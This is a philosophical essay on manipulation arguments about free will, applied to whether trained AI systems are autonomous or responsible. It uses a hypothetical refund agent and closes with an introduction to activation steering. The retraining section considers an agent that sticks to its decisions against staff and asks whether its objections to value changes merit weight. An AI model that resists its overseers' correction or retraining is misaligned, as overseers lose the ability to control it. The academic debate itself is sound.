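A compatibilist could accept Mele's verdict on Beth and simply adopt a historical theory. Derk Pereboom's argument is meant to defeat compatibilists of every kind. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and Pereboom tells the story four times. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists the compatibilist conditions that Plum meets in every version:

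- He acts in character, and nothing constrains him.
- He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt requires.
- His deliberation is moderately responsive to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require.
- He can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

The cases differ only in what causes him to reason as he does.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Change from the previous case |
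|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate | |
| 2 | Neuroscientists who created him programmed him to be selfish much of the time | They no longer control him directly |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist | Upbringing replaces programming |
| 4 | He grew up normally in a world where determinism is true | No special training, only ordinary causes |

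Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one and not the other. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else whose actions are determined. Pereboom says the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. He adds that Plum still wouldn't be responsible if a machine that came into existence by chance did the scientists' work.

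In the 2001 version of Case 1, the scientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics complained that this left hardly any agent to judge. The single push of a button comes from a later version. The step from Case 2 to Case 3 is also open to question, because a child whose parents train him hard can still ask questions and notice when their lessons don't fit what he sees, and it isn't clear that programming would allow this.

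### Diana and Ernie

Mele devised another argument that avoids these difficulties because the manipulator acts only once, before her victim exists. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a man who will bring the event about, so she assembles the zygote in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy, rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that a certain action is best, and does exactly what Diana planned. (Mele later adds that she planned everything else in his life too.)

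The zygote argument then runs:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the origin of Ernie's zygote and the origin of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

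Mele himself is undecided, because he is unsure about premise 1. He sees no way around premise 2.

The arguments about Plum and Ernie have the same form. The first premise is that the manipulated person isn't free or responsible, and the second is that ordinary people in a deterministic world don't differ from him in any way that matters. Philosophers who reject the first premise give what is called a "hard-line" reply, and those who reject the second give a "soft-line" reply.

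### Telling the story backwards

McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* begins its hard-line reply with Case 4, in which Plum is as complex as anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse or pride, resent an insult and be grateful for a favour. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism should be undecided about whether he is responsible. If, as Pereboom says, the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally undecided about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. But the argument depends on her being sure that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that Plum *is* responsible.

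Pereboom replies that an undecided person may still be open to persuasion. If she finds Case 1 clear and Case 4 murky, the first can help her make up her mind about the second. McKenna concedes that Case 1 carries some weight, but he wants other cases to count as well. People don't control how a religious conversion or the birth of a child will change them, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. He also describes Ann, whose childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy, and who came to see life as something she must not waste. She regards this history as a source of her freedom, and Pereboom admits that people's natural reaction to her counts against his view.

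Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, takes a similar approach to Ernie's case. John and Mary have a son after their contraception fails. It would be odd to think that the failed contraception affects whether he is responsible for what he does at thirty. It would be equally odd to think that his responsibility would be affected if his parents had wanted a child, or had hoped for a certain kind of child. Fischer keeps adding to their intentions until they are as detailed as Diana's, and finds no point at which their son's responsibility disappears. In a second story, a robot with no goals implants the zygote, and then Diana replaces the robot.

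Fischer calls the result a "dialectical stalemate". If we start with Diana, premise 2 leads us to doubt that ordinary people are responsible, and if we start with John and Mary, it leads us to think Ernie is responsible. That seems right, and a stalemate is enough for a compatibilist who only wants to defend her view. But Fischer takes the hard line only in some cases. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where the mechanism that produces Plum's decision is not his own.

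Patrick Todd tries to break the stalemate by arguing that incompatibilists need to claim only that Ernie deserves *less* blame than usual. If ordinary determined people are no different from Ernie, determinism would reduce their blame too, and Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept that. But Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney, whom De Marco and Cyr mention, reply that compatibilists can. Compatibilists hold that people may be responsible in a deterministic world, which leaves open how much blame they deserve there.

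### Is it Diana's plan that matters?

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If Diana's manipulation helps make him unfree, then he differs in a way that matters from ordinary people, whom nobody has manipulated. If it contributes nothing, we should still judge him unfree when it is removed. Kearns tests this with cases in which Diana's plan fails. In one, she miscalculates, and Ernie lives a life quite unlike the one she intended. In another, he discovers the plan and rebels. His actions are still determined, but Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call him unfree.

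Todd answers that something can help us see a fact without being part of what makes it true. On his view, Diana draws our attention to the determinism, which would make Ernie unfree with or without her. This is possible in principle, just as dye brushed onto a metal part can reveal a crack it didn't cause. But an engineer can check for the crack in other ways, while incompatibilists and compatibilists disagree about what any other check would show in Ernie's case. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, adds that if the part of the story that makes Ernie seem unfree isn't what makes him unfree, we have reason to distrust the impression.

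Kearns objects to the step from manipulated people to everyone else. His objection would not help a compatibilist whose own theory wrongly implies that Ernie or Plum is free. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, considers this implication the real danger, because the cases may be counterexamples to the leading compatibilist theories even if the no-difference premise fails.

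Schlosser mainly disputes premise 2. He points out that Diana could not control thirty years of a man's life just by choosing a zygote. She also has to place it in circumstances that will interact with it at every step as she intends. He then imagines Eduard, who has a normal birth and childhood. If Diana merely arranges a situation in which Eduard will break a promise, he still seems responsible, because the situation brings out the character he already has. But if she arranges every situation that forms or transforms that character, Schlosser thinks Eduard is no longer free. He argues that Ernie is in much the same position and that ordinary people are not.

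Schlosser has found a real difference, but it may not affect freedom. In any deterministic world, a person's zygote and circumstances together lead to exactly one life. Diana adds only the intention that Ernie live that life, and he could have thought and done all the same things if the same zygote had arrived in the same circumstances by luck.

### The same change without a manipulator

On another soft-line reply, the difference lies in how the victim acquired her attitudes. People have capacities for controlling their mental lives, such as assessing their values, endorsing them, and keeping or revising them as a result. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, uses "bypassing" to mean acquiring attitudes by a route that doesn't engage these capacities. The psychologists bypassed Beth's capacities because they gave her no reasons to reject morality and no chance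 to object.

Bypassing can't always remove responsibility, because it happens to everyone. Mele describes Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes hidden "snack" messages at him and produces an urge about once a day. Carl can resist these urges and gives in to about 5% of them. He seems just as responsible for those snacks as he would be if the urges had arisen normally. Mele therefore reserves his verdict for much more drastic changes. He holds that a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

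- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
- After the change, she either could not bring herself to do otherwise or could do so only because of other values that the bypassing had given her.

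Beth meets all four conditions and Carl doesn't.

If bypassing is what matters, it should make no difference whether anyone intended it. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Beth until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her values in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible for the murder she then commits, it can't be because somebody manipulated her.

Xiaofei Liu used a case like this against bypassing theories. In Liu's Machine Induction case, a machine that nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals. The signals give Plum his character and prompt him to think in certain ways, and he kills White. Liu thinks Plum is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world. If bypassing theorists say Plum isn't responsible, they must say the same of everyone in such a world, and so give up compatibilism. If they say he is responsible,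 they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the signals, which is the hard line they wanted to avoid.

De Marco replies that the story could describe two different events. In the first, the signals turn a kind man into a killer overnight. Plum would then meet Mele's conditions and not be responsible, but the same wouldn't be true of everyone else, because people in a deterministic world can still assess and revise their values. In the second, the signals only prompt Plum to see his situation in a certain light, as a friend's provoking remark might. In that case he is responsible, and it is easy to accept that he would also be responsible if a manipulator had sent the signals. For changes between these extremes, De Marco suggests that Plum may be partly responsible.

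This deals with Liu's dilemma and explains why Beth and Natalie seem alike. But it doesn't help bypassing theorists with Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. They have to take the hard line on him or find some other difference.

### Whose intention explains the action?

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a difference that would cover Ernie's case. They identify the source of an action as the earlier cause most robustly connected to it, meaning the one whose connection to the action would survive the widest range of changes in circumstances.

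Suppose that Ernie kills his aunt for her money, and imagine twenty ways his life might have gone differently, such as a kinder teacher or a better job. His greed would still have led him to kill her in, say, twelve of them. Diana would have foreseen each change and adjusted the zygote to suit, so her intention would have led to the killing in all twenty. Her intention is the most robust cause, so by this test she is the source. Without Diana, some state of the world before Ernie's birth would still have led to the killing, but it might have done so in only two of the twenty variations, because small changes along the way would have led to a different outcome. His greed would then be the most robust cause, so the killing would have its source in him.

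The test allows determined people to be the sources of their actions without ignoring earlier causes. It also explains why a persistent manipulator seems worse than a careless one. If the psychologists would have returned every night until Beth killed George, their intention explains his death better than her values do. If they implanted Chuck's values and then lost interest, her values may well be the better explanation, and the test seems to count her as the source. Someone who agrees with Mele about Beth will find that hard to accept, because the psychologists did the same thing to her in both cases.

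Critics have also found that robustness is ambiguous. A causal connection can be robust because it holds in many different surroundings or because it holds under many different changes to the cause itself, and these two measures may identify different sources. The critics argue that any way of resolving the conflict either gives the wrong verdict on who is responsible or no longer distinguishes manipulation from determinism.

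In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias object to Diana's foresight. They argue that the manipulation argument wrongly assumes that determinism implies someone could predict the future perfectly in a world with laws like ours. However, a manipulator may not need perfect foresight. De Marco and Cyr discuss versions in which there is a small chance that the victim will fall unconscious just before deciding. If he stays awake and does what the manipulator wanted, he seems no more responsible than he would be without that chance. These versions also create a problem for philosophers who think that freedom requires indeterminism, because a manipulated person can meet that requirement too.

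### Does Plum decide at all?

Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't act at all in Case 1, whereas nearly everyone else in this debate assumes that the victims act and asks only whether they act freely. He compares the case with Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and then produces the nerve impulses that carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is entirely up to the scientist, so most philosophers deny that the man moved it. Buckareff argues that Plum likewise intends to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists then make it up for him. If he is right, Plum doesn't decide anything, whereas an ordinary person in a deterministic world does, so Case 1 differs from Case 4 and Pereboom's argument fails.

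Buckareff doesn't think all outside help has this effect. If a reliable implant took over the function of a damaged part of Plum's brain, Plum would still be the one deciding. But he thinks a device that carried out the neuroscientists' plan would have the same effect as the neuroscientists themselves.

Buckareff's argument is convincing for the version in which the scientists produce Plum's every state, but less so for the version with the button. There, the scientists make Plum more selfish and he then reasons his way to a decision, much as someone might after a rival had deliberately put him in a bad mood. They know what he will decide, but they don't do the reasoning for him. Even if Buckareff is right about the button, his argument doesn't extend to Beth, whose psychologists have finished by the time she wakes up, or to Ernie. Manipulators who take over the process of deciding may leave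 no agent behind, but a person whose values they change is still an agent if they then leave her to act on those values, even though she will act differently.

### How people judge manipulated agents

Since these arguments rely on our reactions to the stories, psychologists and philosophers have measured those reactions. *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, by Cova, describes an influential experiment that Chandra Sripada published in 2012. Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, takes a baby called Bill from an orphanage and raises him to hate Mrs White. Bill grows up, calmly thinks it over and kills her. Participants held him less responsible than a Bill who hadn't been indoctrinated. The difference was linked to a belief that the killing didn't reflect who Bill was "deep down inside". Sripada then added a paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong and knew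 the truth about Mrs White. After reading this version, most participants said that he killed her of his own free will.

In five studies by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015), participants read about people who did wrong in circumstances that somebody else had brought about. They blamed the wrongdoer less if the other person had intended the act, but only if the act matched that intention precisely. In seven experiments by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017), participants judged victims of manipulation least responsible when the manipulator had bypassed their mental states. These results fit both main soft-line replies, since intentions and bypassing each had an effect.

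Cova tested whether the moral quality of the act also matters. People tend to believe that others are good at heart, so they more readily attribute good deeds than bad ones to a person's true values. He therefore expected manipulation to reduce a person's responsibility more for a bad deed than for a good one. In his first study, 391 participants read Sripada's longer story or a version without the manipulation, and Bill either killed Mrs White or saved her. Cova combined ratings of responsibility, blame or praise, and desert into one score from −3 to 3. Manipulation lowered the score for the killing from 2.61 to 1.29 but barely changed the score for the rescue, which was 1.44 without manipulation and 1.31 with it.

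He then tested a version of the zygote argument on 532 people. A goddess called Diane creates Bill, expecting that at thirty he will either kill his aunt for her money or found a homeless shelter, depending on the version. In some versions she is certain of this, and in others she gives it a 95% chance. In the control version she doesn't create him. The table shows the average ratings.

| Version | Killing: responsibility | Killing: free will | Shelter: responsibility | Shelter: free will |
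|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane creates Bill and is certain | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| Diane creates Bill and is 95% sure | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| Diane doesn't create Bill | 2.73 | 2.72 | 1.82 | 2.27 |

Even when Diane was certain, 88% of participants had a responsibility score above zero, so most of them rejected the first premise of the zygote argument. Participants held Bill significantly less responsible for the killing in both versions in which Diane created him than in the control version, but whether she was certain made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that people are reacting to determinism.

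The moral quality of the act affected responsibility, as Cova predicted, but ratings of free will fell significantly for both the killing and the shelter when Diane created Bill. In the first study, about 95% of participants agreed that an unmanipulated Bill acted of his own free will, and 65% agreed when Dr Z had raised him, whether he killed Mrs White or saved her. Cova did not discuss these ratings, because he was interested in responsibility. They suggest that people see manipulation as a threat to freedom whether the act is good or bad, but will still praise someone for a good deed. Cova's explanation in terms of a person's true self also doesn't fully fit the shelter case, since participants thought the act came less from Bill's true self when Diane had created him, but held him no less responsible.

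In a further study with 1,111 participants, Cova separated the effect of creating Bill from the effect of predicting what he would do. Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. Whether Diane created Bill or merely foresaw his action made no significant difference to participants' ratings of his responsibility. It did affect their ratings of his free will when he returned the wallet. The average was 2.29 if Diane predicted this with certainty and had no part in creating him, and 1.74 if she had created him. When he kept the money, the averages were 2.12 and 1.98, too close to count as a difference.

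## Is building and training an AI system a form of manipulation?

The psychologists changed Beth's values in one night, while the refund agent's maker spent months giving it its values. If Beth's history makes her unfree, the agent's history may give even more reason to call it unfree, since Beth at least had a character of her own before the psychologists changed her.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's history prevents it from being responsible, even if engineers could give it every capacity, including consciousness and emotions. People who deny that robots can be responsible usually point instead to something robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and engineers can answer that they will add it to the next generation.

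### An argument from the robot's history

Hakli and Mäkelä begin by comparing robots with groups such as companies. A company can reach decisions that don't simply reflect what its members want, which is one reason to treat it as an agent. But people set it up to serve their own purpose and design the procedure by which it decides. Mäkelä had argued earlier that this makes it unfair to hold the company itself responsible. A robot's purposes also come from its makers. Unlike a company, though, which can act only through its members, a robot can act with no human involved. So Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why the makers' influence should still matter once the robot acts without them.

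Mele tells a story about two philosophers. Ann loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her colleague prefers a more varied life, so their dean hires brainwashers to give the colleague Ann's values. The two women now have the same psychology. They enjoy the same work, and if they examined their lives, they would reach the same conclusions. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, present capacities cannot guarantee autonomy, because both women have the same capacities. A robot could then have the same psychology as a responsible person and still lack autonomy.

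The robot differs from the colleague in that nobody destroyed any earlier values of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore rely on Mele's idea of a compelled value, a value that an agent can't get rid of and didn't arrange to be stuck with. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with such values. They are compelled even though the devil doesn't bypass the agent's capacity to assess reasons, since the agent had no such capacity until then.

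The argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. Actions that stem from compelled values are not autonomous.
3. Engineers have to give a robot some basic goal, because without one it would do nothing, including learn.
4. The robot can't get rid of this goal and didn't arrange to have it, so the goal is compelled.
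5. Everything the robot does stems from this goal, either directly or through what the goal led it to learn.
6. Therefore the robot is not morally responsible for what it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä cautiously present this as an explanation of why people feel that robots aren't moral agents. They defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

One argument against robot autonomy is that robots are programmed. An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Defenders of the argument answer that being determined doesn't by itself take away autonomy, because autonomy depends on the kind of determination. Gudmunsen (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, replies that this doesn't address the objection, since many of the critics are compatibilists who already agree that determined people can be autonomous. They object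 that a condition on an agent's history strict enough to exclude robots will exclude people as well.

The complaint seems justified. A newborn baby wants food and warmth and wants pain to stop. She didn't arrange to have these desires and will never get rid of them, so they meet the definition of compelled values. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt her on the grounds that evolution isn't an engineer, since they say that compulsion need not come from an agent. They could reply that people grow far beyond their first desires, as the soldier's son did when he gave up nearly everything his father had taught him. But he did so partly because bloodshed made him uncomfortable, and he hadn't chosen that reaction. If he is still autonomous, a robot whose learned values could change as much as his shouldn't be denied autonomy merely because one basic goal stays fixed.

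The third premise also fits language models less well than it fits the robots Hakli and Mäkelä had in mind. They treat the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in reinforcement learning, as one of the system's desires. But the training algorithm uses those scores to adjust the weights. Nobody scores the refund agent when it reads a customer's letter, and its network need not contain the aim of scoring well. It has the dispositions that training produced, and it is still stuck with them because its weights don't change while it works.

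### Design as hidden control

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, begins by distinguishing limiting what someone can do from controlling how she chooses. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and will stop Y from doing anything that wouldn't hurt Z. If Y wants to empty Z's bank account anyway and does so, she may be responsible. Now suppose X has secretly shaped Y's beliefs and desires so that she can't conceive of doing anything but harm Z. Courtenage thinks Y is not responsible in this case, even though she does exactly what she wants. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of control covert nonconstraining control.

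Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. One of his examples is software that sorts people by their faces into possible liars and everyone else. It can't add a category for faces it likes, or stop work because it disagrees with the method. Its makers chose its goals and methods, because otherwise they couldn't rely on it to do the job they built it for.

Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. Companies are designed, as machines are, but he argues that their members keep the manipulation from being total. A company's design did not produce its members' values, and a board that comes to care about pollution can rewrite the company's goals. Engineers can also rewrite a machine's goals, but they are not parts of the machine.

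In his view, adding randomness wouldn't free the machine, because the random draw and the instruction to obey it are both part of the design. Letting the machine rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. The point about randomness is right, but the argument about rewriting would also count against human freedom. A woman who revises her values also has to judge the new ones by standards she already holds, and those ultimately derive from some she never chose.

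The word "covert" may also not fit the training of a language model. Courtenage says that a machine, like a manipulated person, is unaware of what makes it choose as it does. But a language model's training text may well include long descriptions of how companies train language models, and its maker can tell it the rest. This knowledge probably makes little difference. If someone told Beth what the psychologists had done, she might still want to kill George. Cyr adds that ordinary people don't know exactly where their own characters came from, so freedom can't require such knowledge.

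Courtenage does allow that one kind of machine might be responsible for what it does. He imagines a robot that is given only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and has to learn how from the people it meets. Because its designers fix so little, the robot might be free enough to be responsible, just as people can be free despite their teachers' influence. He thinks there may be a threshold for how much designers can fix before a robot is no longer responsible, but admits he can't say where it lies.

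### Where training falls on this scale

Training seems at first to be a weak form of design, because no programmer wrote the refund agent's dispositions and most of its training text came from people who had no plans for it.

However, developers also test the result and train again if they dislike it. A mother who never tells her son what to say, but sends him back to his room until he says it, is controlling him quite closely. We can allow for this with the test that Deery and Nahmias proposed, which looks for the cause that would have led to the same result under the widest range of changes. Suppose that the refund agent has three dispositions:

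| Disposition | How it arose | If training had gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| Pays late customers who were ill | Raters preferred it, and the maker tested for it | The maker would have kept training until it appeared |
| Trusts formally worded letters more | From patterns in the pre-training text that nobody checked | It might never have appeared |
| Refuses letters with an unusual layout | By accident | It might never have appeared, and the maker would have removed it if anyone had noticed |

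By this test, the maker is the source of the agent's leniency toward the sick but not of its respect for formal wording. So we can't place a trained system at a single point on Courtenage's scale, because some of its dispositions are nearly as much the maker's work as a line of code would be, while others were unexpected to everyone.

The surprising dispositions aren't more autonomous, though. Nobody planned the agent's trouble with unusual layouts, but it is a defect, and it would be strange to call it one of the agent's own values. Giving designers less control may remove one obstacle to self-government without making the agent any more self-governing.

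Training by feedback also resembles the way people praise and blame each other. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) describes a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts, so the man is more likely to turn up next time. But his reason to turn up was the promise, which he made before his friend resented him. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame shape people's behaviour directly and their grasp of moral reasons at best indirectly, and writes that "we are programming one another". If our practices of holding people responsible require only reliably good behaviour, a robot that reliably follows moral rules could qualify, even though it would fall short of moral autonomy.

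Raters do something similar when they score a model's answers. A high score makes similar answers more likely but doesn't indicate what was good about them. The man at the bar can ignore his friend if he decides the friend is being unfair, but a change to the weights takes effect even if the network could have produced a good objection to it. In this respect training is closer to manipulation than an ordinary upbringing is, although it leaves much more undecided than the design of the face-sorting software does.

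### What it would take to build a responsible agent

Gudmunsen's article *Designing responsible agents* (2025) answers Hakli and Mäkelä more directly. It argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that some theories make them much harder to build than others.

The replies to Plum's and Ernie's cases help explain why the difficulty varies. On Frankfurt's theory, the builder only has to produce the right structure of desires, and their origin is irrelevant. On theories that rule out bypassing an agent's capacities, a builder may install the agent's first values, since the agent has no capacities yet to bypass, but is restricted in what it may do to the agent later. The requirement is more demanding on a theory that attributes an action to its strongest source, because the agent's own deliberation would have to explain the action better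 than the builder's intentions do.

Gudmunsen's thesis had reached a stricter conclusion by developing this last kind of theory. On its version, an agent is not responsible for an action if *another agent's* action is the causal source, in roughly Deery and Nahmias's sense. Gudmunsen restricts the condition to agents because of an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. We still blame the driver even if the pothole is the strongest cause of the crash, and Gudmunsen infers that only another agent can remove an agent's responsibility in this way. Ordinary people can be responsible for what they do because evolution and chance explain so much of what they are like. According to the thesis, systems built by the usual methods of machine learning are not responsible for most of what they do, because their designers remain the strongest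 cause of it. Gudmunsen recommends trying to evolve artificial agents instead.

The thesis preserves human responsibility, but it also implies that Natalie is autonomous after the storm and that Beth is not autonomous after the psychologists' visit. Gudmunsen accepts this result for a similar case, but anyone who thought that the storm excused Natalie will reject it. The conclusion about machine learning is also hasty if designers are the strongest cause of only some of a system's dispositions.

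### Starting with values one didn't choose

Cyr's point that nobody controls the character they start with rests on a regress. Suppose a woman acts freely today only if she earlier controlled the character she acts from. To exercise that control freely, she would have needed to control her character at a still earlier time, and so on. Because her life had a beginning, the series ends with a character she did not control. So either nobody is ever free, or people's first free actions come from characters that somebody or something else gave them.

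Cyr draws the same conclusion about artificial intelligence. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", a household robot named Andrew asks a court for his freedom. The judge doubts that freedom would let Andrew do anything more, and Andrew answers that he might do the same things "with greater joy". Cyr takes this answer to show that Andrew has desires about how his own desires lead him to act, as Frankfurt's theory requires. If so, having been built does not make Andrew less free than a person.

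Cyr also holds that freedom comes in degrees. A beginner at tennis has some control over where her serve lands, and an expert has much more. A child's first free actions are like the beginner's serve, and she becomes freer as she examines and reshapes the character she started with. On this view, Beth has some freedom, but less than most adults.

This helps Andrew, who has decades in which to change, much more than it helps the refund agent. The agent starts each conversation with the same weights and keeps nothing from earlier conversations unless someone has set up a way to store it. So even if Cyr is right about starting points, the agent never gets far from its own. A system that kept a record of its decisions, noticed that it had been too hard on people with poor handwriting, and changed how it decided would be closer to the kind of agent he describes.

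### Does retraining override anyone?

Developers usually start pre-training with random weights. The network can't do anything useful yet and has no values to lose, so training it differs from what the psychologists did to Beth. If manipulation is objectionable because it bypasses a person's capacities, that can't explain why a newly trained network would lack responsibility. It can't explain why Ernie would lack it either, as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes. Someone who still objects has to appeal to compulsion, as Hakli and Mäkelä do, or to the mere fact that another agent shaped the network.

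Later training may be different, depending on what there is to override. After pre-training, a network can continue a conversation about a refund as a generous clerk or a mean one, based on how the text begins. It is hard to find a settled character in such a network, so the first round of fine-tuning seems to form a character rather than destroy one.

But suppose the refund agent has been lenient for a year. It cites the customers' illness when it explains its decisions, and it sticks to those decisions when the shop's staff argue for refusal. Then the maker retrains it overnight to refuse. This looks more like what happened to Beth. The shop could have given the agent a reason to weigh by telling it that forged letters had cost the shop thousands, but retraining works even if there is no reason the agent would accept.

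Even so, the agent fails one of Mele's conditions, because it wasn't responsible for having its old values. Its leniency also came from training. If that earlier training left it with no values of its own, retraining can't take any away. A critic therefore can't consistently claim both that the agent was never autonomous and that retraining violated its autonomy.

The maker might try to avoid the problem by training the agent to welcome retraining. But the agent's consent would then be another product of training, so it would be worth little as permission. The same is true to some extent of a man who agrees to an operation because his parents taught him to trust doctors. His consent is worth more if he would refuse a dangerous operation. Similarly, we would have more reason to take the agent's consent seriously if it accepted some changes to its values and objected to others, for sensible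 reasons.

### Blame and action

The arguments so far concern autonomy and responsibility, and the critics of robot responsibility don't conclude from them that a designed system doesn't act. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that robots make decisions and plan. Courtenage calls artificial entities "predetermined persons", by which he means intentional agents whose choices others have configured. Manipulators who change someone's values also depend on their victim to act on those values. The dean in Mele's story needed the colleague to go on acting, because he wanted her to do philosophy for twelve hours a day.

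Some agents, such as great apes, are not responsible for their actions. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares artificial agents with infants as well as great apes, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) likewise treats agents that can be responsible as a subset of all agents.

One kind of blame may also still apply to a system that was built and trained. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal, gathers the same information and does the same thing. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis's conduct shows his indifference to morality, so does Tesber's. On their view, this makes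 Tesber blameworthy in the limited sense that its action reveals something bad about it, which doesn't require that it deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation.

An agent's history seems to matter much less for this kind of blame. If Travis's father had raised him to care about nothing except money, driving over the man would still be ruthless. So suppose a shop had its refund agent trained to care only about savings, and the agent turned away a woman who had been in hospital. She could be right to call the decision callous, though she should still send her complaint to the shop.

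### May makers choose the values that suit them?

If an AI system were an agent and had moral standing, meaning that its interests counted for their own sake, its makers could wrong it through the goals they gave it. It is uncertain whether any present system has moral standing.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza worried in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that companies would be tempted to build artificial beings that deserve as much consideration as people but would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They proposed that makers should give any such being self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones its makers would selfishly impose. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral standing to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

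Bartek Chomanski, whose work Gudmunsen discusses, argues that designing artificial people can be wrong because of their makers' attitude. He imagines artificial servants whose deepest fulfilment is attending to human needs. They can reflect on this desire, but it is so strong that they would almost never choose another career. Their programmers acted as if they were entitled to choose the servants' lives for them, and Chomanski calls this manipulative even though the servants are content. Maciej Musiał goes further, arguing that intentionally designing an artificial person is always manipulative. He suggests choosing its desires at random. Gudmunsen doubts that this would help, because somebody still has to write the list of possible desires. Random selection isn't obviously better for the artificial person either, since it might give her a passion she can never satisfy.

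Steve Petersen sees nothing wrong in principle with making artificial people who want to serve. Several arguments support this view. A person who loves doing laundry and gets to do it is living as she wants. It is also hard to say who is wronged, since nobody existed beforehand whom the maker could have treated better, and a being with quite different desires might have been a different person. And a value isn't suspect merely because it suits the people who instil it. Parents, for example, want their children to be considerate partly because considerate children are easier to live with.

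But the same reasoning would permit creating a being that is delighted to destroy itself to save its owner a small expense, which is much harder to accept. The problem seems to be that this being sees no worth in a life that everyone else ought to value. Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirement that such beings have self-respect would rule it out, and Petersen could accept that requirement and still defend creating a person who loves doing laundry.

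Their demand for freedom would require makers to give up more. Someone made to love laundry but free to explore other values may come to prefer gardening and stop doing the laundry. She might also come to enjoy cruelty, so her freedom needs limits, as a child's does. A reasonable compromise might let makers start her off with a love of laundry, as long as she can question it and has some real chance of outgrowing it.

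The difference between first training and retraining matters here, even if neither affects whether she is an agent. The argument that there is no victim applies only to the values she starts with. If she has come to love gardening and her owner has her retrained to love laundry again, the owner has taken something from someone who already existed and cared about it.

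## Steering a trained model while it runs

Suppose the shop thinks its refund agent has become too lenient. There are quicker ways to change it than retraining. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) sorts the methods by what they alter: the model's weights, the text it reads, or the process that generates its reply.

| Route | What changes | In the refund example | How long it lasts |
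|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and instructions | The text the model reads | The shop tells the agent that forged letters have cost it thousands | While the text is in front of the model |
| Further training | The weights | The maker rewards refusals | Until someone trains it again |
| Activation steering | The numbers passing through the network | An engineer adds a "strictness" vector | While she keeps adding it |

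Activation steering is the closest engineers have come to the neuroscientists who press a button just before Plum deliberates. It leaves the weights and the customer's letter unchanged.

### From contrasting answers to a changed decision

When a language model processes a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next layer for every token. In Llama 2-7B, the small model that Braun studied, the list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. If h is the list at one layer, activation steering replaces it with

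h′ = h + αv

Here v is another list of the same length, called a steering vector, and α is a number that sets how strongly to apply it. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The later layers process h′ just as they would have processed h.

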